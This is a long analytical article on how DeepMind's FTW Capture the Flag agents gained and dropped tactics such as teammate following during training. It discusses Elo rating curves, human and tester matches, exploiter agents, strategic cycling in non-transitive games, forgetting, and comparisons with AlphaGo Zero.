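Training thirty agents for 450,000 games each takes a lot of computation, but a simpler game might be enough for some of these experiments. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a grid version of Capture the Flag, with four players in two teams. Walls divide the map into rooms and corridors, each player sees only part of it, and three hits put a player out of action for a while. Researchers could repeat training many times in such a game,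 and agents would still have to choose between attacking, escorting and defending. But seeing and moving are much easier on a grid, so if the FTW agents followed their teammates because they kept getting lost, agents on a small grid might never start following theirs.

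## Whether the agents kept getting stronger

The agents could have changed their tactics without getting better, or while getting worse. For example, an agent that stops following its teammate because its reward weights have shifted might win fewer matches. DeepMind's researchers measured playing strength throughout training, against people as well as other agents, so their results can show whether the agents improved as their tactics changed.

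### The rating curve

The training system's Elo ratings compared each agent only with the rest of the current population, so if all thirty agents had improved equally, their ratings would not have changed. Jaderberg and colleagues based the rating curve on separate evaluation matches that mixed snapshots from different stages of training with simpler versions of the agent, scripted players and people. This put an agent with 50,000 games of training on the same scale as one with 400,000.

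On this scale, an agent that moves randomly has a rating of about 500. Synced's *DeepMind AI Reaches Human-Level Performance in Quake III Arena* (2019) gives 1,050 for average human players and 1,300 for strong ones. According to DeepMind's updated post, the FTW agents passed average players after about 100,000 games and strong players after about 180,000, and finished with a rating near 1,600.

| Games played | Approximate rating | Tactics at about this stage | Expected win rate for two such agents against two from the row above |
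|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | Random movement | |
| 100,000 | 1,050 | Camping has probably appeared | 99.8% |
| 180,000 | 1,300 | Following is common or becoming so | 95% |
| 450,000 | 1,600 | Following has mostly gone and defence has increased | 97% |

The tactics can be matched only roughly to the ratings, because the researchers described their timing as early, midway or late. The midpoint of the run was 225,000 games, so following teammates was probably near its peak soon after the agents overtook strong human players. It then mostly disappeared while the agents' rating rose by roughly another 300 points.

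The FTW agents' rating rose more slowly as training went on, as is usual in learning. They gained about 55 points per 10,000 games before they reached the average human level, about 31 between there and the strong human level, and about 11 after that. Jaderberg and colleagues report no drop in the rating at any stage, and in their updated post they describe the curve as rising steadily.

A smooth population curve can hide setbacks for individual agents. If one agent out of thirty loses 300 points, the average falls by only 10. Population-based training may then replace that agent with a copy of a stronger one, which removes the setback from later measurements. The curve is good evidence that the whole system kept improving, but weaker evidence that each network would have done so without being replaced.

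The curve also doesn't show that giving up following made the agents stronger. If better aim and navigation had added 320 points in the second half of training and the loss of escorts had taken away 20, the rating would still have risen by 300. The curve does rule out a large loss of strength that the agents' other improvements failed to offset.

### Building up the agent one part at a time

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained four simpler versions of the agent. The simplest learned by self-play from match results alone, using UNREAL, an earlier DeepMind method that gives a network extra learning tasks such as predicting rewards. Each of the other three added something to the one before. The table also shows their scores in fetch, the matches without opponents.

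| Version | What it added | Flags per match in fetch | Seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play on match results | | Not reported | |
| Self-play with Quake's points | Rewards for events during the match | 9 | 33 |
| Population training with Quake's points | Thirty agents, with matchmaking and copying | 14 | 21 |
| FTW without the temporal hierarchy | Reward weights that evolve | 23 | 13 |
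| Full FTW | The temporal hierarchy | 37 | 8 |

Against opponents, the agents that learned only from results stayed close to the random agent's rating. Self-play with Quake's points produced much better agents, but they never reached the level of strong human players. Their skill "plateaus" below that level in the preprint, but "peaks" there in the updated post. A plateau would only mean that the agents had stopped improving, while a peak followed by a fall would be a sign of instability.

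The rating chart does not show whether the population kept the FTW agents improving after self-play had stalled. The full agents also had evolved rewards and the temporal hierarchy, and the chart has no curves for the two versions in between. A curve for population training with Quake's points would be the most useful addition. If it also levelled off, the population alone could not explain the FTW agents' continued progress.

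The gain from each part in the fetch results also depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The hierarchy raised the score by 14 flags in agents that already used evolved rewards and population training. It might have added much less to a self-play agent that could barely find its way back to its base.

### What fetching flags reveals about cooperation

The fetch scores come from 10,000 matches on new indoor maps 17 cells across. In each match, two copies of the same agent had five minutes to bring home as many flags as possible. None of the versions in the table had trained on this task. The researchers intended the task to measure how well agents cooperate while navigating an unfamiliar map.

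Two players can score more often by cooperating better, even if they navigate no faster. *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (The New York Times, 2019) reports that a new flag appears at the opponents' base as soon as a player brings the previous one home. Suppose the trip between the bases takes T seconds. Two players who run everywhere together make a round trip for each flag, so they score once every 2T seconds. If one player instead reaches the opponents' base just as the other arrives home, the pair scores once every T seconds.

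Taking turns can therefore at most double a pair's score if the players' speed and routes stay the same. The full FTW agents fetched about four times as many flags as the self-play agents, so faster or more direct travel must account for at least a factor of two. The increase from 23 flags to 37 is less than a doubling, so either better coordination or better navigation could account for all of it.

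The scripted players are a useful comparison because they know the whole map. They averaged 14 flags, with almost no difference between difficulty levels. If they made a round trip for every flag, perfect turn-taking at the same speed would double that to 28. To reach 37, the FTW agents would have to travel about 1.3 times as fast as the scripted players if they took turns, and about 2.6 times as fast without coordination. Some coordination is therefore likely, unless the scripted players wasted a lot of time.

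The researchers also trained agents specifically for fetch, with a reward for each pickup and each capture. These agents averaged 44 flags with the temporal hierarchy and 30 without it, again a difference of 14. The hierarchy's advantage in this test therefore does not depend on training against opponents.

Mark Riedl, an artificial intelligence researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating. In his view, they only responded to events in the game, whereas human players exchange messages. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork but pointed to agents that wait in the opponents' base for the next flag, which makes sense only if they can rely on a teammate to carry the current one back to their own base.

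These positions are compatible. An agent can learn to head for the opponents' base whenever its teammate is about to score, without any message or shared plan, and the pair will fetch more flags. The disagreement is partly about whether to call that collaboration. Making one FTW agent stand still could at least show how much it contributes. A pair that had been taking turns perfectly would drop from 37 flags to about 18, while a pair in which one agent did all the useful work could stay at 37.

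### Playing with and against people

Jaderberg and colleagues drew the players for each evaluation match at random, so an agent could have unfamiliar teammates and could earn a high rating only by playing well with many different ones. Teams had one to four players, although the agents had trained only in pairs. The maps were 13 to 21 cells across, compared with 13 or 17 for the indoor maps used in training. The agents continued to play well under these conditions.

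The forty human players took part in five tournaments of eight people each. Each person played seven mixed matches, in which teammates and opponents could be other people, full FTW agents or FTW agents without the hierarchy. The players did not know which was which and could not talk to one another.

No team of two people beat a team of two FTW agents. People beat such a team only when they had an agent as a partner, and even then their chance of winning was 5%. This is close to what the ratings predict. An average player with an FTW partner should beat two FTW agents about 4% of the time, and a strong player about 15%, which averages to about 6% with four average players for every strong one. These matches helped determine the ratings, so the agreement is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that adding teammates' ratings together works reasonably well for mixed teams.

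Seven matches are too few to rate one person accurately, so the researchers grouped the best 20% of the forty participants (eight people) as strong players and the rest as average. If they chose the eight using the same matches, some of them were probably lucky, and the group's true level may be a little below 1,300. The agents would then have overtaken the strong players somewhat before 180,000 games. These players were the best of forty people who had played first-person games before, a lower standard than professional play.

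The ratings also cannot show whether the agents improved through better tactics or through quicker, more accurate tagging. When the researchers cut the trained agents' tagging accuracy to 40%, below the human average, their win rate against Bot 3 players fell from nearly 100% to 90%. Slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds after an opponent appeared did not change their win rate, but slowing them to 448 milliseconds reduced it to 85%.

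Against the agents that trained with a 267-millisecond delay, professional games testers won 30% of their matches, strong players 21% and intermediate players 12%.

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, which suggests their advantage came more from getting around the map and choosing where to be than from winning direct encounters. Some of the human wins may belong to mixed teams, because the researchers also counted what delayed agents did as people's teammates. Two people playing together might have won less often. DeepMind's post doesn't chart the delayed agents' tactics over training, so we don't know whether they too took up following and then dropped it.

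### Two testers on one map

Two professional games testers learned to win consistently on one fixed map by avoiding the routes the agents used most. The testers had six hours of practice, enough for at most 72 five-minute matches, while the tournament players had little time to study the agents. The agents had not trained on that map and did not learn during the study.

When the map changed for every match, the testers won 25% of the time, drew 6.3% and lost about 69%. IEEE Spectrum compared the two results and concluded that people could still beat the software in a well-studied set-piece battle.

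The result on the fixed map reveals a weakness that the ratings could not. In the rating matches, nobody played the same agents on the same map repeatedly, so nobody could learn their routes. Training didn't expose the weakness either, because an indoor map almost never came up twice and opponents could not prepare for an agent that always left their base the same way. Being predictable didn't hurt the agents' results during training, so nothing pushed them to drop the habit, however long training continued.

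But the testers' success did not carry over to new maps, as it should have if they had found a general counter to the agents' tactics, such as a way to draw defenders out of their base. Their method depended on knowing where the agents would go in one particular maze, and five minutes is too short to learn that for a new one.

The testers also benefited from learning the fixed map's layout, which the agents had to explore again in each match. Comparing them with testers who knew the map but had never watched the agents would show how much of the improvement came from knowing the layout. Researchers could also keep training the agents on that map against opponents who used the testers' method. If the agents soon learned to vary their routes, the weakness was a lack of experience that more training could fix.

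The testers' 25% win rate is fairly impressive. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored about 28% on changing maps. The Elo formula then puts each tester near 1,520, about 80 points below an FTW agent. That is far above the tournament's strong players, who rated 1,300, although the testers had much more practice and could talk. On the fixed map, the same testers would rate above the same agents, so a single strength rating cannot represent both results.

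The testers played against only the finished agents, so their results cannot show whether the agents became easier or harder to exploit as their tactics changed. An agent from the middle of training might have varied its routes more than a late one, even though it was weaker overall.

### Strong agents that lose to a specialist

Two people playing for a few hours may also miss weaknesses that a learning program would find. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically with agents for competitive Pokémon battles, in which each player chooses four creatures from a team of six. Their best agent used only one team. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. But strong human players adapted and beat it after enough games in a row.

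The researchers then trained exploiters, agents meant only to beat one fixed opponent. As opponents, they chose the highest-rated agent from each of four groups, which had trained with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. Each exploiter started from a network that imitated human play. After three million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four agents.

Angliss and colleagues measured an agent's exploitability by the exploiter's best result across all team pairings, so an exploiter could succeed by finding one favourable match-up, much as DeepMind's testers succeeded on one map. Pokémon battles are very different from Capture the Flag, and the FTW agents were much further ahead of their human opponents than the Pokémon agents were. Even so, the exploiters' results show that an agent can beat good players on first meeting and still have weaknesses that a dedicated opponent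 can exploit almost every time.

DeepMind could apply the same test to snapshots of the FTW agents from 100,000, 200,000 and 450,000 games, training an exploiter against each for the same length of time. If the exploiters did worse against later snapshots, that would mean the agents had become harder to exploit as well as stronger on average. If they did equally well against all three, the agents' rating had risen without reducing this kind of weakness. The exploiters should play on maps that change between games, because on a fixed map the test might only confirm that knowing the route matters.

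A higher rating also does not guarantee a win over every lower-rated agent. The highest-rated of the Pokémon agents trained with one team, at 1,768, lost 83 of 100 games to an agent rated 1,717. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that games such as Quake contain enormously long cycles of strategies in which each beats the one before and the last loses to the first. The strategies in the proof are weak and artificial, and the researchers expect cycles to matter less among strong players, so the proof does not show that the FTW agents went through such a cycle.

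The rating matches offer little direct evidence on this point, although they included snapshots from many stages of training. The researchers filled all four places in each match at random. With a pool of twenty kinds of player, for example, two copies of a particular late agent would meet two copies of a particular early one in only one match in 80,000. The expected win rates between stages of training therefore come almost entirely from the Elo formula, and an early pair that could beat the finished agents would barely affect the curve.

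## Telling replacement of a tactic from forgetting and cycling

The FTW agents' rating rose during training, which rules out a collapse in overall strength but doesn't show what happened to the tactics they dropped. At least four processes could have made the counts of teammate following rise and then fall, and they would leave the agents with different abilities at the end of training.

The agents may have replaced following with a better tactic. A pair that splits up might win more often against every kind of opponent, including pairs that stay together.

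The agents may have kept the tactic but used it less. An agent from late in training might still escort a flag-carrying teammate past two strong opponents, but that situation seldom arises against the scripted Bot 3 players.

The agents may have forgotten the tactic of following a teammate. Each training update changes the network that produces all of an agent's behaviour, so training that improves separate attacks can damage a skill that no longer earns reward. An agent can lose the ability to follow a teammate or the ability to beat a pair that uses this tactic. The second loss is worse because opponents can exploit it.

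Or the strategies may have cycled. If separate attacks beat escorts, home defence beats separate attacks, and escorts beat home defence, agents could move from one to the next indefinitely, beating the previous strategy each time without improving overall.

### The same counts with different results

Counts of tactics cannot distinguish replacement from forgetting or cycling, as an invented example shows. Researchers save snapshots of an agent from early, midway and late in training. Two copies of each snapshot play 1,000 matches against Bot 3, and the researchers calculate the average number of clips per match for each tactic.

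| Snapshot | Camping | Following | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Middle | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Late | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The researchers then let two copies of one snapshot play two copies of another. One possible result is steady progress, in which each snapshot beats all the earlier ones. Each percentage is the win rate of the snapshot at the start of its row.

| Steady progress | Against early | Against middle | Against late |
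|---|---|---|---|
| Early | | 30% | 16% |
| Middle | 70% | | 30% |
| Late | 84% | 70% | |

Another possible result is a circle, in which the early snapshot beats the late one.

| Circle | Against early | Against middle | Against late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | | 30% | 70% |
| Middle | 70% | | 30% |
| Late | 30% | 70% | |

The counts are the same in both cases, because they come from matches against Bot 3. Each snapshot also beats the one just before it 70% of the time in both cases, so comparing neighbouring snapshots would make even the circle look like steady progress. Only matches between early and late snapshots distinguish the two cases.

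### Equal ratings for uneven matches

Elo ratings can't represent the circle. When every pair of snapshots plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings make each snapshot's expected number of wins equal its actual number. In the circle, each snapshot wins 70% of its matches against one opponent and 30% against the other, an average of 50%. Equal ratings reproduce those averages, so all three snapshots get the same rating and the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning every match. Each of these predictions is off by 20 percentage points, and playing more matches would not correct the error.

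The FTW agents' ratings rose from about 500 to about 1,600, so the training run as a whole was not a closed cycle like this one. But ratings can rise even when an early snapshot beats a late one, if the matches include other players. Suppose the pool also contains a pair of Bot 3 players, which the early snapshot beats 60% of the time, the middle one 80% and the late one 95%. If all pairings are equally common, the three snapshots' fitted ratings are about 95, 114 and 128 points above Bot 3's, so they rise through training. Based on these ratings, the late snapshot should beat the early one 59% of the time, but it wins only 30%.

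A reversal as complete as this is unlikely between the middle and end of the FTW run, because the gap in ratings was too large. Two finished agents had a combined lead of 600 points over two agents from 180,000 games into training, which gives an expected win rate of 97%. For the older pair to win half the time, its style would have to be worth an extra 600 points against this opponent. A smaller weakness would be much easier to miss, because the rating curve would look almost the same if the finished pair won 85% of these matches instead of 97%.

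Distinguishing replacement from forgetting and cycling requires playing snapshots against one another and publishing the full table of results. Jaderberg and colleagues used snapshots in their evaluation matches but reported the results as Elo ratings. The preprint's supplement gives win rates for different types of agent, scripted players and people, but not for one snapshot against another.

Such a table for ten snapshots would have covered 45 pairings. At 200 matches per pairing, it would have taken 9,000 matches, fewer than the 10,000 that the researchers played to measure flag fetching.

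### Self-play in a game without a best player

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why beating the latest opponent is not enough to show that an agent has improved overall. Self-play assumes that the game is transitive, so that a version which beats the last one also beats all earlier ones. This is true in a game where ratings fully determine the chance of winning. In a non-transitive game, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another.

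They illustrate the problem with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc. If agent v has coordinates (v₁, v₂) and agent w has coordinates (w₁, w₂), then v's score against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Agent v beats agent w when the score is positive. The score is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

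*Disc Game Dynamics* describes self-play as a movement in the direction that most improves an agent's score against a copy of itself. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) writes this as

dx/dt ∝ ∇_w f(w, x), evaluated at w = x

where x is the agent's current position and f is the score. For the disc game, the direction at (x₁, x₂) works out as (x₂, −x₁). This is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the agent travels clockwise around a circle and never gets any closer to the centre or the edge.

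Suppose an agent at distance 1 from the centre moves 10 degrees clockwise in each round of training.

| Rounds of training | Score against the previous version | Score against the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.17 | −1.00 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0 |

The agent beats its previous version in all 36 rounds. Against the original version, it improves for the first nine rounds, then gets worse until it loses as badly as possible after 27. After 36 rounds it is back where it started.

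A small pull towards the centre would make the agent spiral inwards to it instead of circling. At the centre, the agent draws with every opponent, so none can exploit it.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used a similar idea to train Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself under regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. The researchers began with a strong penalty and large adjustments, and later reduced both together. They write that matching the two damps learning that would otherwise cycle or become chaotic. With added search during play, Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against the most decorated human Stratego player, drew four and lost one, even though he could look for weaknesses between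 games and the program could not adapt to him.

The FTW agents had a comparable setting, the entropy cost, which rewarded them for varying their actions. But population-based training changed the entropy cost and the learning rate separately, whereas Ataraxos kept the corresponding settings in step.

Most games are neither fully transitive nor fully cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player game of this type is the sum of a transitive part, where the score depends only on the difference between the two agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, where every agent's wins and losses average out to zero.

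This can reveal a problem even in a table where every snapshot beats all the earlier ones. Suppose the middle snapshot beats the early one 80% of the time, the late one beats the middle one 80% of the time, and the late one beats the early one only 60% of the time. These win rates are 30, 30 and 10 percentage points above the 50% expected in an even match.

Each snapshot's rating in the transitive part is its average result against all three snapshots, counting a match against itself as zero. The ratings are −13.3 for early, 0 for middle and +13.3 for late.

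| Match | Actual advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle against early | 30 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Late against middle | 30 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Late against early | 10 | 26.7 | −16.7 |

In the cyclic part, middle beats early, late beats middle and early beats late, each by 16.7 points. The transitive part is just large enough to hide this cycle in the match between late and early. Results like these could arise if the late agents had partly forgotten how to deal with early tactics. Researchers should therefore check whether the late snapshot beats the early one, and whether it does so by as much as the other results suggest.

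Even a complete table of snapshots can miss a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to be beaten by others may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed. If the FTW agents never discovered a tactic that beats late defence, no snapshot would contain it and the table would look transitive. Researchers could search for such tactics by training exploiters against the late agents.

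### When old tactics can return

Forgetting can produce a cycle even if one agent could, in principle, beat all the others. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues discuss this risk for learners that create challenges for one another. They call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum and cite Capture the Flag as an example of the approach. Two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, also worked on the FTW agents.

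They argue that if agents forget old policies, a new generation may lose to an older one, which allows "long-extinct traits" to return. In Capture the Flag, this could happen with camping. Agents learn to camp in the opponents' base, and their opponents learn to check that base for campers, so camping stops working and disappears. Checking for campers then wastes time, so agents lose the habit. The next time an agent happens to camp, nobody stops it and the tactic spreads again.

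The counts would rise and fall as they do in rock-paper-scissors, but for a different reason. No choice in rock-paper-scissors beats both of the others, whereas an agent that kept checking its base and was good at everything else could beat both campers and non-campers.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could continue training a late agent against a mixture of early and middle opponents. If it learned to beat both, it had probably forgotten something that it could relearn. If every gain against one group came with a loss against the other, the tactics would be more likely to form a real cycle, at least for a network of that size. Both groups are needed because an agent that practised against only the early opponents might forget how to beat the middle ones during the test.

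The usual way to protect against forgetting is to keep older policies as opponents, which the FTW system did not do. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that an agent facing all past policies equally often wastes many matches on opponents far too weak to teach it much. If the FTW run had chosen opponents this way, about 22% of them would have come from the first 100,000 games. By the Elo formula, two finished agents would have at least a 99.8% chance of beating any pair from that period. Most of those matches would teach the agents nothing, but an unexpected loss would reveal a weakness.

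Dropping a tactic isn't harmful in itself. Leibo and colleagues note that Go and chess programs also discarded moves they had favoured, presumably because they had found better ones. Whether dropping a tactic matters depends on how the agent performs when an opponent uses it again.

Leibo and colleagues also separate a strategic choice, such as whether to attack or defend, from the skill of carrying it out. Agents can return to an earlier choice and carry it out much better. Home base defence rose again late in the FTW run, but an agent that guards the flag well is more skilled than one that cannot find its way out of the base. The frequency of a behaviour can therefore cycle while skill steadily improves. Matches between early and late defenders could show how much the execution had improved.

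### Whether cycles matter less at high skill

Wojciech Czarnecki and Max Jaderberg, two of the main researchers behind the FTW agents, later worked on a theory of where cycles occur. They and their colleagues compare the strategies in a game to a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because very bad strategies lose to almost everything. The middle is wide because many styles there have different strengths and weaknesses. Near the top, the best players have few weaknesses left, and the result depends mostly on skill.

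The proof that Quake contains very long cycles uses strategies that decide the winner from a shared list, unlike ordinary rival tactics. Each strategy first signals its identifying number through small movements that the opponent can see. Both players then look up who should win, and the other player loses on purpose if necessary. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle.

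A player making 60 movements a second for ten minutes can signal 36,000 bits, which allows a cycle of at least 2^36,000 strategies. The FTW agents made 4,500 decisions in a match, so at one bit per decision they could signal a little under 4,500 bits and still have time to decide the result. That would allow an astronomically long cycle, but training agents to win would be unlikely to produce ones that signal like this.

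To study what this means for training, Czarnecki and colleagues consider an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. From bottom to top, the layers get larger until the middle and then smaller.

Their training method starts with a population of fixed strategies. At each step, it replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats every current member. The researchers proved that this always reaches the top if the population has at least as many members as the largest layer has strategies. If one member is already above that layer, the population only needs to be as large as the highest layer that any member occupies.

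Keeping several strategies in a population stops it from cycling back to old ones. In a layer that contains only rock, paper and scissors, a population of one can go from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. If the population contains both rock and paper, a new strategy has to beat both to join. Scissors loses to rock, and nothing else in the layer beats both, so the next strategy has to come from a higher layer.

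Real games do not have such tidy layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies into Nash clusters. They find a mixture of strategies that no other strategy can beat on average, put the strategies in that mixture into the first cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. Each cluster as a whole at least draws with the later ones, although individual strategies in it may lose. The size of a cluster measures how many styles coexist at that level of skill.

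"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured nine games and found the spinning-top shape in all of them. Eight were small board games: Hex on a 3 × 3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, noughts and crosses, a version of noughts and crosses in which completing a line loses, and Connect Four. For each of these, the researchers sampled about 1,000 strategies by varying how thoroughly a search program looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. For the ninth, StarCraft II, they used results from 900 agents produced by the AlphaStar project.

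Quake was not among the nine games. StarCraft II is the closest to it, but the researchers caution that their results describe the agents produced by AlphaStar's training and may not represent StarCraft II as a whole. AlphaStar trained new agents to beat old ones that had never trained against them, which made the early agents look unusually weak. A table of FTW snapshots would not have this particular bias, because the late agents did not practise against stored early ones.

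The researchers also simulated training in the sampled games, starting with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. In the real games, small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied between games, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. No population was large enough to prevent cycling in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game defined by Elo ratings.

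Human chess games also fit the spinning-top account. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed more than a billion games from two chess websites. They counted cycles of three and measured the size of Nash clusters at different ratings. Both measures were highest among mid-rated players, between about 1,300 and 1,700, where ratings were most common, and declined towards the top. FTW ratings include some of the same numbers but use a different scale, so they can't be compared with chess ratings.

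If Capture the Flag has the same spinning-top shape, cycles should have mattered most while the FTW agents were mediocre and less as they became strong. Late cycling would then be less likely, but it is uncertain how close the agents came to the highest possible skill. They were far stronger than the human players in the tournament, but those players may have been well below that level.

### From two players to changing teams

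These results apply to two-player games in which one side's win is the other's loss. Capture the Flag fits if we treat each team as a single player, since the layout of the indoor maps gives neither side an advantage. But the FTW system trained individual agents that changed partners between matches.

Thirty agents can form 435 pairs, and those pairs can play 82,215 different matches in which no agent is on both teams. A table in which each team is two copies of one agent covers only 435 of the possible match-ups. An agent that does well with its own copy might do badly with other partners, so such a table could misrepresent how useful its tactics were during training.

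Another possible explanation for the decline of following is that agents' expectations of their teammates changed. Midway agents might expect a teammate to escort them, while late agents might expect a teammate to go somewhere else. Either arrangement might work well if both players adopt it. Invented win rates against the same scripted opponents illustrate how this could look.

| First player | Partner | Win rate |
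|---|---|---|
| Midway | Midway | 70% |
| Midway | Late | 50% |
| Late | Late | 70% |

Here, the change from following to separate attacks makes the team no stronger, and neither style has a general advantage. The agents have switched conventions, as a country might switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Researchers would need to test mixed teams to discover that agents with different styles work badly together, because matches between identical pairs would show only that the two teams are equally good.

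The theorem on population size assumes a population of fixed strategies in which each newcomer has to beat every existing one. The FTW system met neither condition. Its agents all kept learning, so a style could vanish from the population without any other agent having beaten it. When the system replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, the copy did not have to beat all the others. Copying could also leave thirty agents with far fewer than thirty distinct styles.

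We also don't know how many styles the population would have needed. Czarnecki and colleagues write that there is no simple way to find the size of the largest layer without searching the whole game. The theory gives a good reason to train a varied population, as DeepMind did, but it can't show that thirty agents were enough.

### A snapshot table from another game

Ding's (2026) self-play study, *ShuttleArena*, includes a table of results between snapshots from different points in training, which the FTW preprint lacks. Ding trained agents in simulated badminton to choose both a shot and the position to move to afterwards, saved a snapshot every 200,000 steps up to six million, and played the snapshots against one another for 200 rallies per pairing. Later snapshots usually won, but in some patches of the table they did worse than a single ranking would suggest. Near 50%, each result has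 a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a single surprising result could be chance. Patches of neighbouring results that deviate in the same direction are better evidence that some styles do well against others.

Ding also compared two ways of choosing opponents, using five training runs for each. Agents that trained mostly against recent snapshots stopped improving after about three million steps. When Ding switched to a wider range of past opponents at that point, the agents continued to improve until five or six million steps. The wider range also included a few more scripted opponents, so older snapshots may not account for the whole difference. Still, a plateau in self-play can come from the choice of opponents rather than the agents' limits.

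Playing more matches makes the results for one training run more precise but does not show whether another run would follow the same path. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), which studies a card game for two teams of two, distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty. It mentions that self-play can cycle but does not claim to have found cycles in GuanDan. For the FTW agents, a single snapshot table could show whether the published run contained a cycle, but it would take tables from several runs to show whether the training method tends to produce cycles.

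Steady counts can also be misleading. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) tested evolving populations on rock-paper-scissors. Two of the three comparison methods kept cycling, while the third stagnated because its population lost diversity. If every agent plays rock, the counts are stable but the population is very easy to beat. Even if the FTW tactics had settled completely by the end of training, that alone would not have shown that the agents had found a robust way to play.

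### Testing what an agent can still do

Matches between snapshots show whether dropping a tactic left an agent vulnerable, but not whether it can still use the tactic. Researchers can test that by putting different snapshots in the same situation. Ding fixed the positions of both badminton players and the shuttle, then compared the shots that snapshots from different stages of training chose, so any change in the shots came from the policy.

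DeepMind could do the same with recordings in which a teammate has just picked up the flag and opponents are close behind. Each snapshot would first have to process the earlier frames of the match, because its choices depend on its memory as well as on what it sees now. It would then take control, and the researchers would count how often it followed the teammate. If late agents followed about as often as midway agents, they had kept the tactic, and the counts fell because these situations arose less often.

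Ding also tested whether agents' learned choice of where to move after a shot helped them win. The agents still chose their own shots, but Ding made them return towards the centre of the court after each one. After six million steps, this lowered their average rating from about 1,683 to 1,429, a gap that corresponds to an 81% chance of winning for the unaltered agents.

A similar test for following would let a midway snapshot take over a late agent's controls whenever the agent's teammate has the flag. If the late agent won less often with these takeovers, that would support the idea that it had found a better tactic than following. The midway snapshot also aims and navigates less well, so the researchers should compare the result with takeovers of the same length when nobody has the flag.

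If a late agent never follows teammates, even when an escort would help, the speed at which it relearns to follow can show how much it has lost. If the original agents needed 60,000 games to learn to follow a flag carrier, and a late agent rewarded for following relearns it in 2,000, the late agent must have kept most of the necessary skills. This alone would not show that it remembered the tactic, because better navigation would also make following easier to learn. Comparing it with a late agent from another run that had never followed its teammates would help separate the two explanations.

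Together, these tests could separate the four processes.

| What happened to following | Late pair against earlier snapshots | Late agent when an escort would once have helped | After practice against a mixture of earlier opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something better replaced it | Wins about as often as the ratings predict | Does something else that works at least as well | Changes little |
| Agents kept it but used it less | Wins about as often as the ratings predict | Still follows | Changes little |
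| Agents forgot it, or how to beat it | May win less often than the ratings predict | May fail to follow even when nothing else works as well | Regains the lost skill and still beats recent opponents |
| Strategies cycled | Loses to at least one earlier snapshot, or wins much less often than predicted | May or may not follow | Improves against some opponents and gets worse against others |

More than one row could apply. An agent might replace following with a better tactic and then, after many games without meeting an escort, forget how to stop one. Its rating would keep rising, and the weakness would appear only when an opponent started escorting its flag carriers again.

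## Tactics gained and dropped by other game-playing systems

Several other systems have taken up tactics and later dropped them as they got stronger, so the rise and fall of teammate following in Capture the Flag is not unusual. Researchers tested older versions of two of these systems directly, and one test found an ability that later versions had lost.

### Corner sequences in Go and openings in chess

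AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing only against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues counted how often it played particular corner sequences (joseki) over three days of training. After 10 hours, its most frequent sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which human professionals also play often. Later it came to favour a variation that people had not known.

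These preferences kept changing after AlphaGo Zero had become very strong. After 36 hours of training it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Similarly, the FTW agents mostly stopped following their teammates only after surpassing strong human players.

The corner counts come from training games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. A corner sequence depends on both players' choices, so it can become rare because one side stops starting it or because the other stops giving the usual reply. DeepMind avoided this ambiguity in Capture the Flag by counting tactics against a fixed, scripted opponent.

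Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. As a safeguard, every 1,000 training steps the new version played 400 games against the best version so far, and it replaced that version in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them. A new version that was only as good as the old one would pass about 2% of the time.

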